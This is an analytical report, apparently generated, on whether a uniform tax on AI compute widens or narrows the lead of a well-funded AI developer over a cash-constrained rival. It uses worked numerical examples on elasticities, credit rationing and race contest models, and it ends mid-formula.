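# How a uniform tax on AI compute affects leading developers and cash-constrained rivals

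## The question and the terms it needs

A compute tax is a tax on buying, renting or using compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A uniform compute tax has the same legal rate for every developer. That rate can still affect developers differently, because some buy far more compute than others and some can raise money far more easily.

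Suppose there are two AI developers, a leader and a laggard. The leader has the most capable AI and buys 100 units of compute a year at $1 billion each. Its investors will supply more money whenever it has a good use for it. The laggard has less capable AI and buys 20 units, which takes all the money it can borrow or raise from investors. A 25 percent tax raises the price of a unit to $1.25 billion. The laggard's $20 billion now buys only 16 units, while the leader can raise another $25 billion and still buy 100.

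On these numbers, the tax leaves the poorer firm short of compute and widens the lead. Two publications make a similar prediction about firms that use AI. ITIF, a Washington think tank, warned in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that higher costs would especially deter smaller firms with fewer resources. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argued that a flat tax on AI output would entrench incumbents, since large firms can negotiate discounts, reserve capacity and run models on their own machines. Neither was writing about rival developers, so applying the argument to them needs some further justification.

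The opposite prediction is that the tax narrows the lead because the bigger buyer owes more. If the leader keeps its 100 units, it owes $25 billion in tax, while the laggard owes $4 billion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) makes the general point that, under a percentage tax on compute purchases, a firm's bill grows with the amount and value of the compute it buys. A $25 billion bill gives the leader reason to economise, and the leader has more compute to cut. If it drops 30 units, it gives up more than the laggard's entire supply.

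This reasoning is incomplete, because a large total tax bill does not by itself make a developer buy less. A developer deciding whether to buy one more unit compares what the unit will bring in with what it costs, and the tax raises that cost by the same $250 million for both firms. The second prediction therefore depends on how strongly the leader reacts to the higher price, which can't be inferred from the size of its bill.

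### What compute is, and what a tax on it covers

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with skilled people needed for all of them. During training, a model learns from large amounts of data through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. This part of development uses the most compute, and at the largest scale it takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Running the finished model also takes compute, since many copies can serve users at once.

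Compute matters to a race because more of it predictably improves general performance, at least for large language models and similar systems. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, add that using more resources is a simpler way to improve performance than using them efficiently, and that the expense has already marginalized academics and smaller companies. But better algorithms raise capability without extra compute. Sastry and colleagues cite the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available.

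"Compute tax" can refer to more than one kind of tax. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an essay in the economist's newsletter Economic Forces, distinguishes a tax on the stock of chips and data centres from a tax on the flow of output, such as the tokens (fragments of words) that a language model produces. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make a similar distinction in *The future of tax policy*, classing a tax on computing resources or AI hardware as a tax on productive capital and a token tax on final users as a tax on consumption.

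In a race between developers, the distinction matters because it affects when they pay. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, say a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, whereas a token tax applies each time someone uses a model. A developer building its next model would owe compute tax before that model had earned anything. A token tax would mostly not apply at this stage, as Faivre and Cen point out. However, the token tax is the one proposed in a bill, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

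### Who pays and who loses

The firm that sends the tax to the government may not be the firm that ends up poorer. Economists call the study of who bears a tax "tax incidence". Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, distinguish statutory incidence (who must legally pay) from economic incidence (who loses real income). Their example is the US payroll tax, which the law splits equally between employers and employees. On the standard view, employees bear all of it through lower wages.

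The burden of a compute tax could shift in the same way. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists data-centre operators and chip importers and exporters as the payers of chip taxes. A developer that rents all its compute would then not pay the tax directly, but it would lose money if the operator raised its rent. A leader that sells access to its models may also recover part of its tax from customers, and Faivre and Cen warn that the cost could fall on smaller firms that build products on other companies' models. That weakens the second prediction a little, since the leader may not bear all of its large tax bill.

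How far the price moves depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. The elasticity of compute demand is the percentage fall in compute bought when its price rises by one percent. If a 10 percent price rise leads a developer to buy 5 percent less compute, the developer's elasticity of demand is 0.5. The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in compute offered when the price sellers receive rises by one percent.

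Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, sets out the textbook model that combines the two. Suppose a small tax of one dollar raises the buyers' price by *b* dollars, so that the price sellers keep falls by 1 − *b*. Buyers and sellers must still agree on a quantity, so the two sides have to cut back by the same amount. With demand elasticity *D* and supply elasticity *S*, that means

*D* × *b* = *S* × (1 − *b*), and so *b* = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

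Whichever side of the market finds it harder to adjust bears more of a tax. With a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, for example, buyers pay only a quarter of it. The example of the leader and the laggard assumed that the whole tax reached developers, which may be too strong. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain for AI chips highly inelastic. If so, chipmakers might absorb part of a compute tax, and the prices developers pay would rise by less than the legal rate.

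However, the textbook model has a mixed record. Benzarti reviews two decades of evidence and finds that who legally pays a tax can affect who bears it, for instance where evasion is common. He also finds that firms keep much of the benefit when value-added tax falls, while consumers bear most of the burden when it rises. A new compute tax would be a rise, which suggests that developers, as the buyers of compute, would bear most of it. This is only a rough guide, because the evidence comes from ordinary consumer markets, whereas a few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips.

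### Being short of cash

A developer is cash-constrained if it wants to buy more compute at the going price but cannot raise the money. A developer that is behind may be unconstrained because it belongs to a company with plenty of cash, while a leader may be struggling to fund its next data centre. An extra dollar is worth more than a dollar to a constrained developer, and the excess is its shadow cost of cash. If the developer would spend that dollar on compute that brings in $1.40, its shadow cost is 40 cents.

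A developer with returns like that may still be unable to borrow, even at a high interest rate. The standard explanation is that lenders cannot see how risky each borrower is, and that a higher rate changes who applies.

Suppose two applicants each want $100 and the lender cannot tell them apart. One has a safe project that returns $130 for certain. The other has a risky project that returns $162.50 four times in five and nothing otherwise, so its average return is also $130. Both apply at 25 percent interest. The lender gets back $125 from the safe borrower and an average of $100 from the risky one, or $112.50 per loan. At 35 percent, the safe borrower drops out because it would owe more than its project returns. That leaves only the risky borrower, and the average repayment falls to $108. The lender does better by keeping the rate at 25 percent and turning applicants away if it runs out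 of money to lend.

According to *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995), the 1981 model by Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed that rationing can arise from this sorting of borrowers. A higher rate may also tempt a borrower to take bigger risks after getting the loan. *Macro-Economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1987) models this effect together with sorting and demands for collateral.

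But if the lender raises the rate to 60 percent, the risky borrower alone repays $128 on average, more than the lender earned at 25 percent. Arnold and Riley (2009), in *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*, proved something similar for the 1981 model with a continuous range of borrowers. They showed that the lender's expected revenue cannot simply rise to a peak and then fall. If rationing occurs, there must be at least two loan rates, and everyone willing to pay the high one gets a loan. In that version, the constrained developer can borrow, but the rate may be too high to make the compute worth buying, so the result may differ little in practice from being refused a loan.

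A developer can also sell shares. Stiglitz notes that later economists found that rationing disappears in the setting of the 1981 model once entrepreneurs can do this. It returns in other models. In Myers and Majluf's *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions* (1984), managers know more about their firm than investors do, and the firm may refuse to issue stock even when this means passing up a valuable investment. If managers believe a share is worth $10 and the market offers $7, issuing stock sells new investors part of the firm at a discount. Investors understand this, so they take a share sale as a hint that the price is too high and offer less. This problem is plausibly severe for a developer that keeps its research secret.

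This shows why a good project does not guarantee funding, and why a developer already at its borrowing limit may be unable to borrow more to pay a tax. We would need to look at a particular AI developer's accounts to tell whether it is short of money.

### A lead as a ratio or a gap

Suppose the tax makes both developers cut their compute by a fifth. The leader goes from 100 units to 80 and the laggard from 20 to 16. The lead is still five to one as a ratio, but it has shrunk from 80 units to 64 as a gap.

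The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here the laggard always ends up with 16 units because its budget is fixed, and only the leader's response varies.

| | Leader's units | Laggard's units | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 |
| Leader cuts nothing | 100 | 16 | 6.3 | 84 |
| Leader cuts a tenth | 90 | 16 | 5.6 | 74 |
| Leader cuts a fifth | 80 | 16 | 5.0 | 64 |
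| Leader cuts three tenths | 70 | 16 | 4.4 | 54 |

The ratio falls only if the leader cuts by a larger percentage than the laggard. The gap falls if the leader cuts more units than the laggard, which here means more than four. So if the leader ends up with between 80 and 96 units, the tax has widened the lead as measured by the ratio but narrowed it as measured by the gap, and each of the opening predictions is right by one measure.

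Which measure to use depends on what the compute does. If each doubling of compute improves a model by roughly the same amount, the ratio is the natural choice, because it shows how many doublings ahead the leader is. If what matters is how many more experiments or copies of its model the leader can run, the gap may be more informative.

### Why the lead matters for safety

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, fixing what the tests uncover and holding back a release if the fix fails all use staff, chips or weeks that could otherwise go into a stronger model. This is the safety–performance trade-off, in which time or resources spent on safety slow a developer in the race, and those spent on performance leave less for safety. The trade-off is only partial, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Where it applies, a lead gives a developer time for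 safety work. A developer three months ahead can spend two months on tests and still release first, while a developer one month ahead cannot. But a wider lead doesn't necessarily make the whole race safer. The leader may use its spare time to pull further ahead, and a laggard may either skip tests to catch up or give up and have no reason to skip them. Researchers use race models to try to weigh these possibilities against one another.

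Showing that a uniform compute tax makes developers more or less careful requires establishing three steps. First, the tax must change how much compute each developer buys, which depends on prices, elasticities and access to money. Second, that change must alter the lead in capability, which might not happen if a laggard has better algorithms. Third, the change in the lead must affect how much care developers take. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a finding that poorer firms cut investment after a tax rise would not show whether the leader then tests its models for longer.

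## How much compute each developer gives up when the price rises

The earlier example assumed that the leader keeps buying 100 units because it can raise the money. Whether it would want to keep buying that many depends on what its last few units bring in. We consider each developer separately, ignoring any reaction to its rival, and assume that the price developers pay rises by the full amount of the tax.

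### A developer that can raise the money

Suppose *C* units of compute bring in *kC*^β dollars, where *k* sets the scale of the returns and β (beta), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they diminish. With β = 0.5, a developer must quadruple its compute to double its income. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same formula for a model's performance because, in experiments, neural networks have improved with compute in roughly this way. Applying the formula to income is a further assumption.

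If a unit costs *p* and the tax rate is *t*, the developer's profit is *kC*^β − *p*(1 + *t*)*C*. It should keep buying until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

β*kC*^(β − 1) = *p*(1 + *t*), and so *C* = [β*k* / (*p*(1 + *t*))]^(1/(1 − β)).

The elasticity of compute demand is therefore 1/(1 − β), which is always above 1. *The Demand for Inputs to the Production Process*, a chapter in a farm economics textbook, derives the same result for a farmer buying a single input and calculates an elasticity of 2 when β is 0.5.

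Take β = 0.5 and a leader that buys 100 units at $1 billion each. These units bring in $200 billion (so *k* is 20), and the hundredth brings in about $1 billion, which is just what it costs. A 25 percent tax raises the price to $1.25 billion, and the leader cuts back to 64 units. Its income falls to $160 billion and its spending to $80 billion, leaving a profit of $80 billion. Had it kept all 100 units, it would have made only $75 billion. (An elasticity of 2 doesn't mean a 50 percent cut here. Elasticities describe small changes, and over a 25 percent rise the cut works out at 1 − 1.25^(−2), or 36 percent.)

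So the leader buys less compute and spends less in total, even counting the tax. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on mining schemes that put miners' computation to practical use, includes a general proof that total spending falls as the price rises wherever elasticity is above 1.

The calculation holds the leader's staff fixed. If the leader can also change how many researchers it employs, it will usually cut compute by more. Researchers with fewer chips are less productive, so the leader employs fewer of them, which makes the remaining chips less productive too. With an exponent of 0.5 for compute and 0.25 for staff, the textbook chapter's formula for this case gives an elasticity of compute demand of 3, and the leader would drop to 51 units.

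### A developer on a fixed budget

A laggard that has *B* dollars for compute, and would like to spend more, buys

*C* = *B* / (*p*(1 + *t*)).

The laggard's elasticity is exactly 1 because its spending never changes, which is why its compute fell from 20 units to 16 in the earlier example. Neither *k* nor β appears in the formula, so the value of extra compute doesn't affect the elasticity.

Much of the economics of cash-constrained firms comes from studies of farming, because farmers pay for seed and fertiliser long before they have a crop to sell. Lee and Chambers (1986), in *Expenditure Constraints and Profit Maximization in U.S. Agriculture*, worked out how a firm maximises profit under a spending limit and tested the theory on national farm data. They rejected the usual model, in which farmers spend as much as is profitable, but could not reject the model with a spending limit.

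Blancard, Boussemart and colleagues (2006), in *Short- and Long-Run Credit Constraints in French Agriculture*, estimated the largest profit that individual farms in northern France could make with and without their spending limits, and treated the difference as the cost of lacking credit. They found that the limits did bind, and that unconstrained farms tended to be larger. However, they had to infer each farm's limit from what it actually spent, and they warn that this overstates the number of constrained farms, since a farm may spend little for other reasons. Similarly, an AI developer with a small compute bill may be unable to raise money, or may just have no profitable use for more compute.

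The two cases differ in the shadow cost of cash, which is zero for an unconstrained firm. *General Multiple-Product and Multiple-Input Conditions*, another chapter on farm economics, explains that such a firm has already bought everything that pays for itself. Suppose the laggard would buy 25 units if it had the money, which makes its *k* equal to 10 when β = 0.5. At 20 units, one more would bring in about $1.12 billion and cost $1 billion, so the laggard's shadow cost of cash is about 12 cents on the dollar.

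A fixed budget is the extreme case of a cash constraint. *Credit Constraints and Productivity in Peruvian Agriculture* (2007) counts farmers as constrained if lenders refuse them, if the cost of arranging a loan deters them, or if the loan would expose them to too much risk. An AI developer might likewise turn down a loan if one bad year would mean losing all its chips.

The laggard may also be able to borrow as much as it likes, but at a higher interest rate than the leader pays. The tax then raises the full cost of a unit by 25 percent for both. If they have the same β, both cut their compute by 36 percent and the ratio stays at five to one. If the laggard's interest rate rises as it borrows more, its elasticity falls between 1 and 1/(1 − β), and is closer to 1 the more steeply the rate rises. Both results are derived here from the demand formula.

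### When the lead widens

If each developer's elasticity stays constant over the price rise, then

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + *t*)^(laggard's elasticity − leader's elasticity).

So the ratio widens only if the leader's elasticity is below the laggard's. This rule, also derived here, follows from the definition of elasticity, and no one has tested it on AI developers. Since both developers pay the same price per unit, the ratio of their compute is also the ratio of their spending, so the lead widens if the laggard's spending falls by a larger percentage than the leader's.

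When the leader is unconstrained and the laggard has a fixed budget, their elasticities are 2 and 1. The laggard loses a fifth of its compute, while the leader chooses to give up more than a third, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's falls from 5 to 4. This is contrary to the usual prediction that a uniform tax hurts the poorer firm most.

The table shows how much the results depend on the leader's elasticity. In every row, the tax is 25 percent, and the laggard ends up with 16 units and owes $4 billion in tax.

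| Leader's elasticity | Leader's units | Ratio | Gap | Leader's tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4.0 | 48 | $16.0 billion |
| 1 | 80 | 5.0 | 64 | $20.0 billion |
| 0.3 | 93.5 | 5.8 | 77.5 | $23.4 billion |
| 0 | 100 | 6.3 | 84 | $25.0 billion |

A developer can owe more tax than its rival and still extend its lead. The leader owes at least four times as much as the laggard in every row, and its bill is highest where its lead grows most, because a developer that hardly cuts back has more compute to pay tax on.

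The gap, which starts at 80 units, widens only if the leader's elasticity is below about 0.18.

If chipmakers absorb part of the tax, the effects shrink but don't change direction. For example, if the price rises by only 10 percent, the ratio in the first row falls to 4.5 rather than 4.

### What is known about the returns to compute

As long as the leader follows the power formula and the laggard has a fixed budget, β affects only how much the ratio narrows. At β = 0.1, the leader keeps 78 units and the ratio is 4.9. At β = 0.8, the leader keeps 33 units and the ratio is about 2.

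We have decent evidence on how compute affects test scores. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. Differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, so the odds of a right answer a little more than doubled. Equivalently, the odds grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.34. If income grew in proportion to these odds, the leader would have an elasticity of about 1.5 and would keep 71 units.

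But there is no particular reason for income to follow the odds on an exam, and a different measure of capability gives a very different answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. It cites estimates that each doubling of training compute adds roughly 4.5 points.

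If a developer's income rises by a fixed sum for every point on the capability index, its income grows with the logarithm of compute, and the same steps give an elasticity of exactly 1. The leader would cut its compute by a fifth, just like a laggard on a fixed budget, and the tax would leave the ratio at 5. If income instead grows in proportion to the exponential of the index, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their calibration, the exponent on compute would be about 6.5. Returns would then increase with scale, and the formula would have no solution, because a developer that could raise the money would always want more compute. Both assumptions fit the same test scores. Choosing between them requires knowing how capability translates into money, and Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on how it raises either economic output or developers' budgets.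 The value of β in dollars is therefore unknown, and 0.5 is only an illustration.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a single developer with no competitors. A better AI model lets the developer charge more per token, but a larger one costs more to train and run. In their central case, the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality. The most profitable model size and amount of training data then each grow at most in proportion to the computation a dollar buys. Training compute depends on the product of the two, which implies an elasticity of up to about 2. If the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality, the limit is nearer 2.9. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true response could be much weaker.

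Hao and Merrill also found that developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year, faster than is justified in the model's central case. Returns may diminish more slowly than Hao and Merrill assumed. Or developers may not be buying compute to maximise profit in the way they modelled, in which case the model may not accurately predict how developers would respond to a tax.

Developers also buy compute to run models for customers, and their demand for it depends partly on how customers respond to prices. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that this demand will be elastic, because cheaper computation makes new uses worthwhile. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how prices affect the number of tokens customers use per request. For a 1 percent price increase, the estimates range from a fall of 0.12 percent to a rise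 of 0.19 percent, depending on the statistical method. Total demand could be much more elastic, because customers may also send fewer requests when prices rise, but these estimates are a reason not to assume a large response.

### Why the leader might barely cut back

The power formula cannot produce an elasticity of 0.3, whatever the value of β. *Price Elasticities Implied by Homogeneous Production Functions*, by the US Department of Agriculture economist Price, makes a related point about a wider family of formulas, in which scaling up every input by the same proportion multiplies output by a fixed power of that proportion. With diminishing returns, all of these formulas imply that a firm's demand for inputs responds more than proportionally to the price of its product. When there is only one input, demand for it responds just as strongly to its own price. Price advised against using such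 formulas where there is reason to think demand is inelastic. The finding that the leader's elasticity exceeds 1 therefore comes partly from the choice of formula, and we should ask whether that formula suits the leader.

It may not if the leader already wants more compute than it can get. Suppose chipmakers can supply it with only 100 units, although it would buy 146 at $1 billion each. With β = 0.5, the tax reduces the amount it wants by 36 percent, to about 93. It therefore gives up only about 7 units, much as if its elasticity were 0.3. If it had wanted more than 156 units, it would give up none at all. A shortage of electricity would work in the same way. (This assumes that suppliers don't cut their prices. If they do, the leader has even less reason to buy fewer chips.)

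A shortage of data can have a similar effect on training. If the developer trains on all the data available, as Hao and Merrill suppose, the best model size depends on the amount of data and not on the price of compute. The elasticity of training compute is then zero, and a tax only raises the cost of training. This would not hold at every price, because a high enough tax would make it unprofitable to use all the data. The developer could also save compute by serving fewer customers.

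The leader may also be buying compute to win an all-or-nothing prize. If it thinks 95 units will get it to some decisive capability first and 80 will not, it has little reason to stop at 80, even if the tax makes the last units look like a bad investment on ordinary returns. The number of units needed to win depends on what rivals do, so estimating it requires a model of the race.

These explanations matter less for a laggard on a fixed budget. It may want the prize just as badly, but its elasticity is still 1 because it has no more money to spend.

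### What could make the laggard lose more

The laggard's elasticity rises above 1 if the tax also reduces its funding. In the example with β = 0.5, the leader cuts its spending by a fifth, from $100 billion to $80 billion, so the lead widens only if the laggard's budget falls by more than a fifth, to below $16 billion. At exactly $16 billion, the laggard buys 12.8 units and the ratio is 5, as it was before the tax. But if the leader's elasticity is 1 or lower, it doesn't reduce its spending, and any cut to the laggard's funding widens the lead.

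Investors might well withdraw from a laggard, since the tax lowers the profit they can expect from backing it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than current revenue, and that investors' expectations largely determine their budgets. They add that nobody has measured well how a developer's capability affects its cost of finance. Investors could lose confidence in a leader too, so which developer gives up more compute depends on which relies more on outside money.

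Borrowing limits can make the loss larger. According to Blancard and colleagues, it is well known that outside finance costs more than a firm's own money, and the extra cost tends to be higher for firms with less wealth. Suppose a lender will provide $1.50 for each dollar the laggard puts in. The laggard's $20 billion budget is then $8 billion of its own money and $12 billion of loans. If lower earnings reduce its own money by $1.6 billion, it can also borrow $2.4 billion less. Its budget falls by $4 billion, or one fifth, which is the cut needed to restore the original ratio.

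The laggard may also end up with too little compute for training to be worthwhile. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, describes the practical unit of frontier compute as a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It also cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget will soon be unable to afford such a run, even without a tax.

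Suppose a competitive model requires 18 of the laggard's units of compute. The laggard can afford them until the tax exceeds 11 percent. As the tax rises to that level, the laggard loses compute gradually, but above it the laggard may abandon frontier training altogether, a sudden drop that a constant elasticity can't describe.

The drop may be less severe in practice. A laggard with 16 units a year could spread the same training run over thirteen and a half months and finish late instead of giving up. *Sovereign by necessity?* also points out that a given level of capability quickly becomes cheap, so the laggard could still build and sell something like last year's best model, though it would no longer compete at the frontier.

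### Moving money between staff and compute

So far we have treated the laggard's compute budget as separate from the rest of its spending. A developer that also pays researchers can move money between compute and salaries, which could make its demand for compute either more or less elastic.

If a developer needs a fixed amount of compute per researcher, the tax will lead it to employ fewer researchers and spend more of its budget on chips, so its elasticity will be less than 1. If researchers can replace compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully so that fewer are needed, the developer will move money from chips to staff and its elasticity will be above 1. Between these cases, its spending on chips can stay the same, which makes its elasticity exactly 1. The textbook chapter on input demand gives an example in which a farmer with a fixed budget always spends half of it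 on each input, though according to the chapter this result depends on the particular formula.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another, and is zero if the firm must use them in fixed proportions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it for research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, meaning that developers could easily replace compute with staff. When they accounted for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow, the estimate fell to about zero.

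To see what this range would mean for the laggard, suppose it spends $20 billion on compute and $10 billion on staff. This split roughly matches an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. The results below are this report's own calculations, using a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Laggard's compute after the tax | Money moved | Ratio if the leader has 64 units |
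|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 units | $1.4 billion from staff to compute | 3.7 |
| 1 | 16.0 units | None | 4.0 |
| 2.58 | 14.0 units | $2.5 billion from compute to staff | 4.6 |

The ratio narrows in all three cases, but the table does not account for the leader adjusting its staff too. The estimates behind the table are weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per firm per year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A laggard that dismisses researchers to keep more compute may also end up with a worse model, so the compute ratio would understate how far it has fallen behind.

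### When the tax ends the constraint

A tax can end a developer's cash shortage by reducing the amount of compute worth buying. Without the tax, the laggard with $20 billion wants 25 units at $1 billion each, so it has 80 percent of the money it needs. At a 25 percent tax and β = 0.5, it wants only 16 units. These cost $1.25 billion each, or $20 billion in total, which it can afford, so its shadow cost of cash falls from 12 cents to zero.

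When the tax is above 25 percent, the laggard's budget no longer limits how much compute it buys, and its demand has an elasticity of 2, like the leader's. A 50 percent tax would leave the laggard with 11.1 units and the leader with 44.4, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's would still be 4. Raising the tax beyond 25 percent therefore doesn't narrow the ratio any further.

This depends on how short of money the laggard was before the tax. If it had the same returns as the leader, it would want 100 units of compute but have only a fifth of the money to buy them. Its shadow cost would start at $1.24 on the dollar and still be $1.00 after a 25 percent tax. It would remain constrained until the tax reached 400 percent.

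It also depends on the laggard's desired spending falling as the price rises, which happens only if its demand without a budget limit has an elasticity above 1. If the elasticity were 0.3, the tax would reduce the compute the laggard wanted only from 25 units to 23.4, and the cost of that compute would rise from $25 billion to $29.2 billion. The laggard's budget would then fall further short of its desired spending than before the tax.

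## What happens when rivals respond to each other

So far we have treated each developer as if it were alone. In a race, the value of the leader's next unit of compute also depends on how much compute the laggard has. Because a tax changes how much compute each developer has, the leader's response to the tax depends partly on the laggard's response.

### A contest in which the tax cancels

A contest success function is a formula that turns rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. In a common version, a leader with *C*₁ units of compute beats a laggard with *C*₂ units with probability

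*C*₁^β / (*C*₁^β + *C*₂^β).

Here β sets how strongly compute affects a developer's odds of winning, whereas earlier it set how strongly compute affects income. With β = 1, a developer with 70 percent of the compute wins 70 percent of the time.

Now write the same formula in terms of money. If the developers spend *M*₁ and *M*₂ and a unit costs *p*(1 + *t*), then *C*₁ = *M*₁/(*p*(1 + *t*)), and likewise for the laggard. The price enters every term in the same way and cancels, which leaves

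*M*₁^β / (*M*₁^β + *M*₂^β).

If the prize is worth *V*, the leader's expected profit is *V* times this probability, minus *M*₁. Neither the price nor the tax appears in this formula or in the one for the laggard's expected profit, and the tax doesn't change how much money the laggard has to spend. Each developer therefore spends what it would have spent without the tax. The odds stay the same, and both developers' compute falls by the same percentage.

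For example, suppose β = 1, the prize is worth $100 billion and compute costs $1 billion a unit. The laggard has $9 billion and spends it all. If the leader spends *M* billion, its expected profit in billions is 100*M*/(*M* + 9) − *M*. This is highest when *M* = √(100 × 9) − 9 = 21, so the leader wins 70 percent of the time. The laggard would like to spend more, because its next dollar would add $2.33 to its expected winnings. If it could raise money freely, both would spend $25 billion and each would win half the time.

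A 50 percent tax raises the price of a unit to $1.5 billion. The leader still spends $21 billion, which now buys 14 units, and the laggard's $9 billion buys 6. The leader's chance of winning is still 70 percent. The ratio of the leader's units to the laggard's is also unchanged, although the gap has shrunk from 12 units to 8.

In the single-buyer example, the leader had an elasticity of 2 and cut back by more than the laggard. Here its elasticity is 1, because the laggard's cut makes the leader's remaining units more valuable. When the leader has 21 units and the laggard has 9, the leader's next unit adds $1 billion to its expected winnings. When they have 14 and 6, it adds $1.5 billion, which equals the new price. If the laggard had kept its 9 units, the leader would have bought 15.5 and its chance of winning would have dropped to 63 percent. But the laggard's fixed budget forces it down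 to 6, so the leader can cut to 14 without reducing its chance of winning.

The tax also cancels out if the laggard can borrow at an interest rate that rises with the size of the loan, because the loan's cost depends only on the amount borrowed. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, studied this type of contest among bidders with limited money. They found that making the odds less sensitive to spending can lead contestants to use up more of the prize's value competing for it. They also warned that spending may understate this loss when bidders have to borrow. A laggard's compute bill may likewise understate what the race costs it.

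### When the bigger spender always wins

With the formula above, the smaller spender sometimes wins. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay their bids. An all-pay auction might suit a race in which a slightly better model takes the whole market.

The closest published match to the cancelling tax is a result about auctions of this kind. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on Che and Gale's 1998 paper of the same title, Kaplan and Wettstein assumed two bidders who may value the prize differently but face the same cost for any given bid. Both bid at random within a range, since a rival could narrowly beat a predictable bid. Kaplan and Wettstein proved that raising the cost of bidding lowers the bids but doesn't change either bidder's average spending or how often it wins.

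Suppose the leader values the prize at *v*₁ and the laggard values it at a smaller amount, *v*₂. On average, the leader spends *v*₂/2 and the laggard spends *v*₂²/(2*v*₁). The leader wins with probability 1 − *v*₂/(2*v*₁). If the values are $100 billion and $60 billion, the leader spends an average of $30 billion, the laggard spends an average of $18 billion, and the leader wins 70 percent of the time. A 50 percent tax would reduce the compute this money buys from 30 units to 20 for the leader and from 18 to 12 for the laggard.

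Neither bidder in that model is short of money. If both instead value the prize at $100 billion but the laggard has only $9 billion, the tax still cancels out. The laggard wins less than 1 percent of the time, however, because the leader can always outspend it. (These results follow from the same method, with a spending limit for the laggard alone.) A limited budget therefore hurts the laggard far more here than in the first contest, where the laggard won 30 percent of the time with the same $9 billion.

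Che and Gale's 2006 reply extends the result to bidders with unequal costs, for instance because one is better at raising money. A fine that increases the money needed for a bid doesn't change either bidder's incentive to spend. The proof also applies to a percentage tax on every unit. But Che and Gale also considered a penalty that adds the same cost to a given bid for both bidders, and this penalty reduces the stronger bidder's advantage.

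The effect of a compute tax could depend on whether the government charges a percentage of the price or a flat amount per unit. Suppose the leader gets a bulk discount and pays $0.8 billion a unit, while the laggard pays $1.2 billion, or 50 percent more. A 50 percent tax raises these prices to $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion, so the laggard still pays 50 percent more. A flat tax of $0.4 billion a unit raises them to $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion, so the laggard pays only a third more. In Che and Gale's model, narrowing the percentage difference in this way makes the bidders compete harder, and their total expected costs rise.

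Their original paper dealt with a limit that neither bidder can exceed at any price. If the values are still $100 billion and $60 billion but neither developer can spend more than $25 billion, the laggard always spends the maximum, because doing so gives it an even chance of winning, which is worth $30 billion to it. The leader also spends the maximum and can't outbid the laggard. The leader's chance of winning falls from 70 percent to 50 percent, and total spending rises from $48 billion to $50 billion. Che and Gale suggest that similar results apply to contestants with limited resources and to limits on research spending.

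A tax can undo this levelling if the limit applies to chips rather than money. Suppose chipmakers will sell each developer at most 25 units. At $1 billion a unit, this has the same effect as the $25 billion limit, and each developer wins half the time. A 50 percent tax raises the price of 25 units to $37.5 billion, but an even chance of a $60 billion prize is worth only $30 billion to the laggard. The laggard will often bid nothing, and the leader's chance of winning returns to 70 percent under Che and Gale's formulas. A uniform tax may therefore help a leader held back by a chip shortage, because it discourages a laggard that values the prize less.

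### When the gap decides the race

The tax cancels in the first contest because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two developers' compute. In another common formula, they depend on the gap. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

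1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)),

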